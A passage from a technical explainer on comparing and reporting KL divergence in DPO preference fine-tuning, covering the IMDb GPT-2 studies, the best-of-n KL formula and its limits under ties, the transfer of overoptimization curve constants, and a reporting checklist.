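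Even when runs use the same loss and beta, the KL depends on the rewards and the reference. Nguyen and colleagues use a small example with four possible actions. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The formula for the optimal policy gives a KL of 0.05 nats at a beta of 1, 2.10 at 0.1 and 2.30 at 0.05. Halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 barely changes the KL because the policy already picks the best action almost every time, and the KL can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If the reference gave the best action a probability of 0.01 and the most common one 0.59, the KL at a beta of 0.05 would be 4.6 nats.

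### Two studies of the same movie-review task

The KL numbers in the DPO paper and Amini et al. look the most comparable. Both papers give a GPT-2 model 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb review, train it to finish the review positively, and report reverse KL summed over the response. A reader might therefore place Amini et al.'s 6.76 nats on the DPO paper's plot of reward against KL to judge whether the policy earned a high reward for its KL.

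The two studies measured KL from different distributions over reviews because their policies started from different models. For the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large for one epoch on part of the IMDb dataset. They chose larger models because the default ones wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. Amini and colleagues started from a smaller public model that someone else had fine-tuned.

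The training also differed. The DPO paper used 25,000 prompts with six preference pairs each, or 150,000 pairs. Amini and colleagues used 5,000 prompts, or 30,000 pairs. The studies also used different classifiers to choose the preferred reviews, so their rewards, like their KL values, can't be compared directly. These differences rule out any conclusion about which study used DPO more efficiently, though they would not prevent a comparison of drift alone if the reference model and KL measurement were the same.

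Response length is the largest unknown in the measurements. Movie reviews are often long, so many responses may have reached the token limit. A KL of 6.76 nats would average 0.135 per token over 50 tokens but only 0.034 over 200. Neither study states the token limit it used when measuring KL, so a reader can't tell whether the policies differ in KL per token or in the limit set on their responses.

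A researcher with both pairs of models could sample from each policy on the same prompts, at temperature 1 and with the same length cap, and estimate its KL divergence from its own reference. The results would show only how far each policy moved from its starting point on those prompts.

If both policies were measured against the smaller reference model, the larger policy's KL would include differences that existed before DPO. Subtracting the KL between the two references would not remove those differences. In the toy example with two references, the policy is 9.2 nats from the first reference, and the first reference is 2.0 nats from the second. The sum is 11.2 nats, but the policy's actual KL from the second reference is 19.3 nats.

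Lee and colleagues and the overoptimization study both trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. This does not make their KL values comparable, because each study needed a fine-tuned reference, and the appendix with the overoptimization study's Gemma results does not describe how that study's reference was made.

### Best-of-n points are calculated, not measured

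Plots of quality against KL often include best-of-n sampling as a baseline. This method draws n responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers usually place it on the KL axis with the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each response's score with u, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. For the reference model's own responses, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best response is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

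The derivation assumes no ties. With ties, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL. Breaking ties at random restores a unique ranking, and the distribution of the winner's position in that ranking has exactly the KL in the formula. But different positions may correspond to the same response, or to responses that the scorer can't tell apart, and merging them can only reduce the divergence.

The table uses the sample sizes that Rafailov and colleagues tested in the DPO paper, where they compared best-of-n with other methods by win rate. The last column gives the true KL for a hypothetical grader that only passes or fails responses and passes 10% of those from the reference model:

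| n | Formula (nats) | True KL with the pass-or-fail grader (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.30 |

With this grader, the KL stops rising at ln 10, because best-of-n can at most choose a passing response every time, but the formula keeps rising with n. The formula is likely to be much closer to the true KL for long, open-ended responses that a reward model scores on a fine scale, because exact ties are rare.

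Even when the best-of-n formula is accurate, it gives a calculated KL rather than a measured one. The formula depends only on n, not on the prompts, the reward model or the length of the responses. Best-of-128 has a KL of 3.86 nats whether the responses have 10 tokens or 1,000, while a DPO policy's sequence KL usually grows with length. If the researcher draws the n responses at a temperature of 0.7, the formula gives the KL from the reference model at 0.7, which may not be the reference used for the other points on the plot.

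By the formula, best-of-n sampling needs about 2,300 samples per prompt to reach 6.76 nats and about 10²⁰ to reach 44.9 nats, so best-of-n baselines cover only the low end of the KL range that DPO runs reach. A plot should mark the best-of-n points as calculated and show them without error bars on the KL axis.

### Why scaling-law constants do not transfer

In the overoptimization study, Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had introduced in 2023 for reinforcement learning. With a and b for the constants, to avoid confusion with DPO's beta, it is

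R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

In the original work, R was the score from a trusted reward model, and the constants depended on the learned reward model's size and the amount of training data. For the DPO runs, the researchers replaced R with the GPT-4 win rate against the dataset's summaries. The fit had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

The a and b from one DPO run can be unreliable for predicting where another will peak, because the predicted KL is very sensitive to both constants. The curve is highest at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the best KL is exp(2a/b − 2). If a is 0.25 and b is 0.1, win rate peaks at 45%, at a KL of 20 nats. Raising a by 10%, to 0.275, moves the peak to 33 nats. A small difference between two experiments can therefore greatly change the recommended stopping point.

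The constants also depend on every choice made in measuring KL. Changing from nats to bits only requires replacing b with b/1.20 and a with (a + 0.18b)/1.20. Changing from sums to per-token averages can also be handled by replacing the constants if every policy writes responses of the same length. But DPO often makes responses longer as KL rises, and by different amounts in different runs. The conversion factor then varies along the curve, so no new pair of constants reproduces it exactly.

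The win rates on the vertical axis are also specific to the experiment, because they depend on the judge and on the summaries that the policy competes against. The formula gives a win rate of zero when KL is zero, but an untuned reference model would normally win some comparisons. Anyone applying the curve elsewhere would at least have to account for this starting level.

The fit does not establish that this curve is correct, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic curve in d had a similar error. Curves that agree over the range of the data can give different predictions beyond it. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the same formula to the forward-KL approximation from preferred responses, which produces different constants even for the same policies. The hump shape is the more general finding because it appeared in several models and losses. Locating the peak for a new run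 requires measuring KL and quality at several of its checkpoints.

### A minimum reporting list

Most of the obstacles above come from missing details that take only a few lines to publish. A KL result should include:

- the exact policy and reference checkpoints, with the data used to fine-tune the reference
- the direction of the divergence, the unit, and whether the value is a sum or an average per token
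- the estimator, and whether the code applied it to tokens or whole responses
- the source and number of the prompts, whether the policy trained on them, and the number of responses to each
- the temperature and any truncation, for both sampling and scoring
- the length cap, whether it includes the prompt, the mean response length and the share of responses cut off
- the value as a number with its confidence interval, even if it also appears in a plot
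- the training step and beta for each value, and a note on any point that comes from a formula

If researchers also published the sampled token IDs with their log-probabilities under both models, others could change the length cap, recompute the average with a different estimator, or score the same responses under a second reference model.

Most of the list fits into a sentence or two. Here is an invented example for a policy like the one at the end of the previous section: "At step 2,000 with a beta of 0.1, KL(π‖π_ref) was 9.2 nats per response (95% interval 8.5 to 9.9), estimated from exact next-token sums over one response to each of 512 held-out prompts. We sampled and scored at temperature 1 without truncating the next-token distribution; responses averaged 185 tokens, and 8% reached the 512-token cap."
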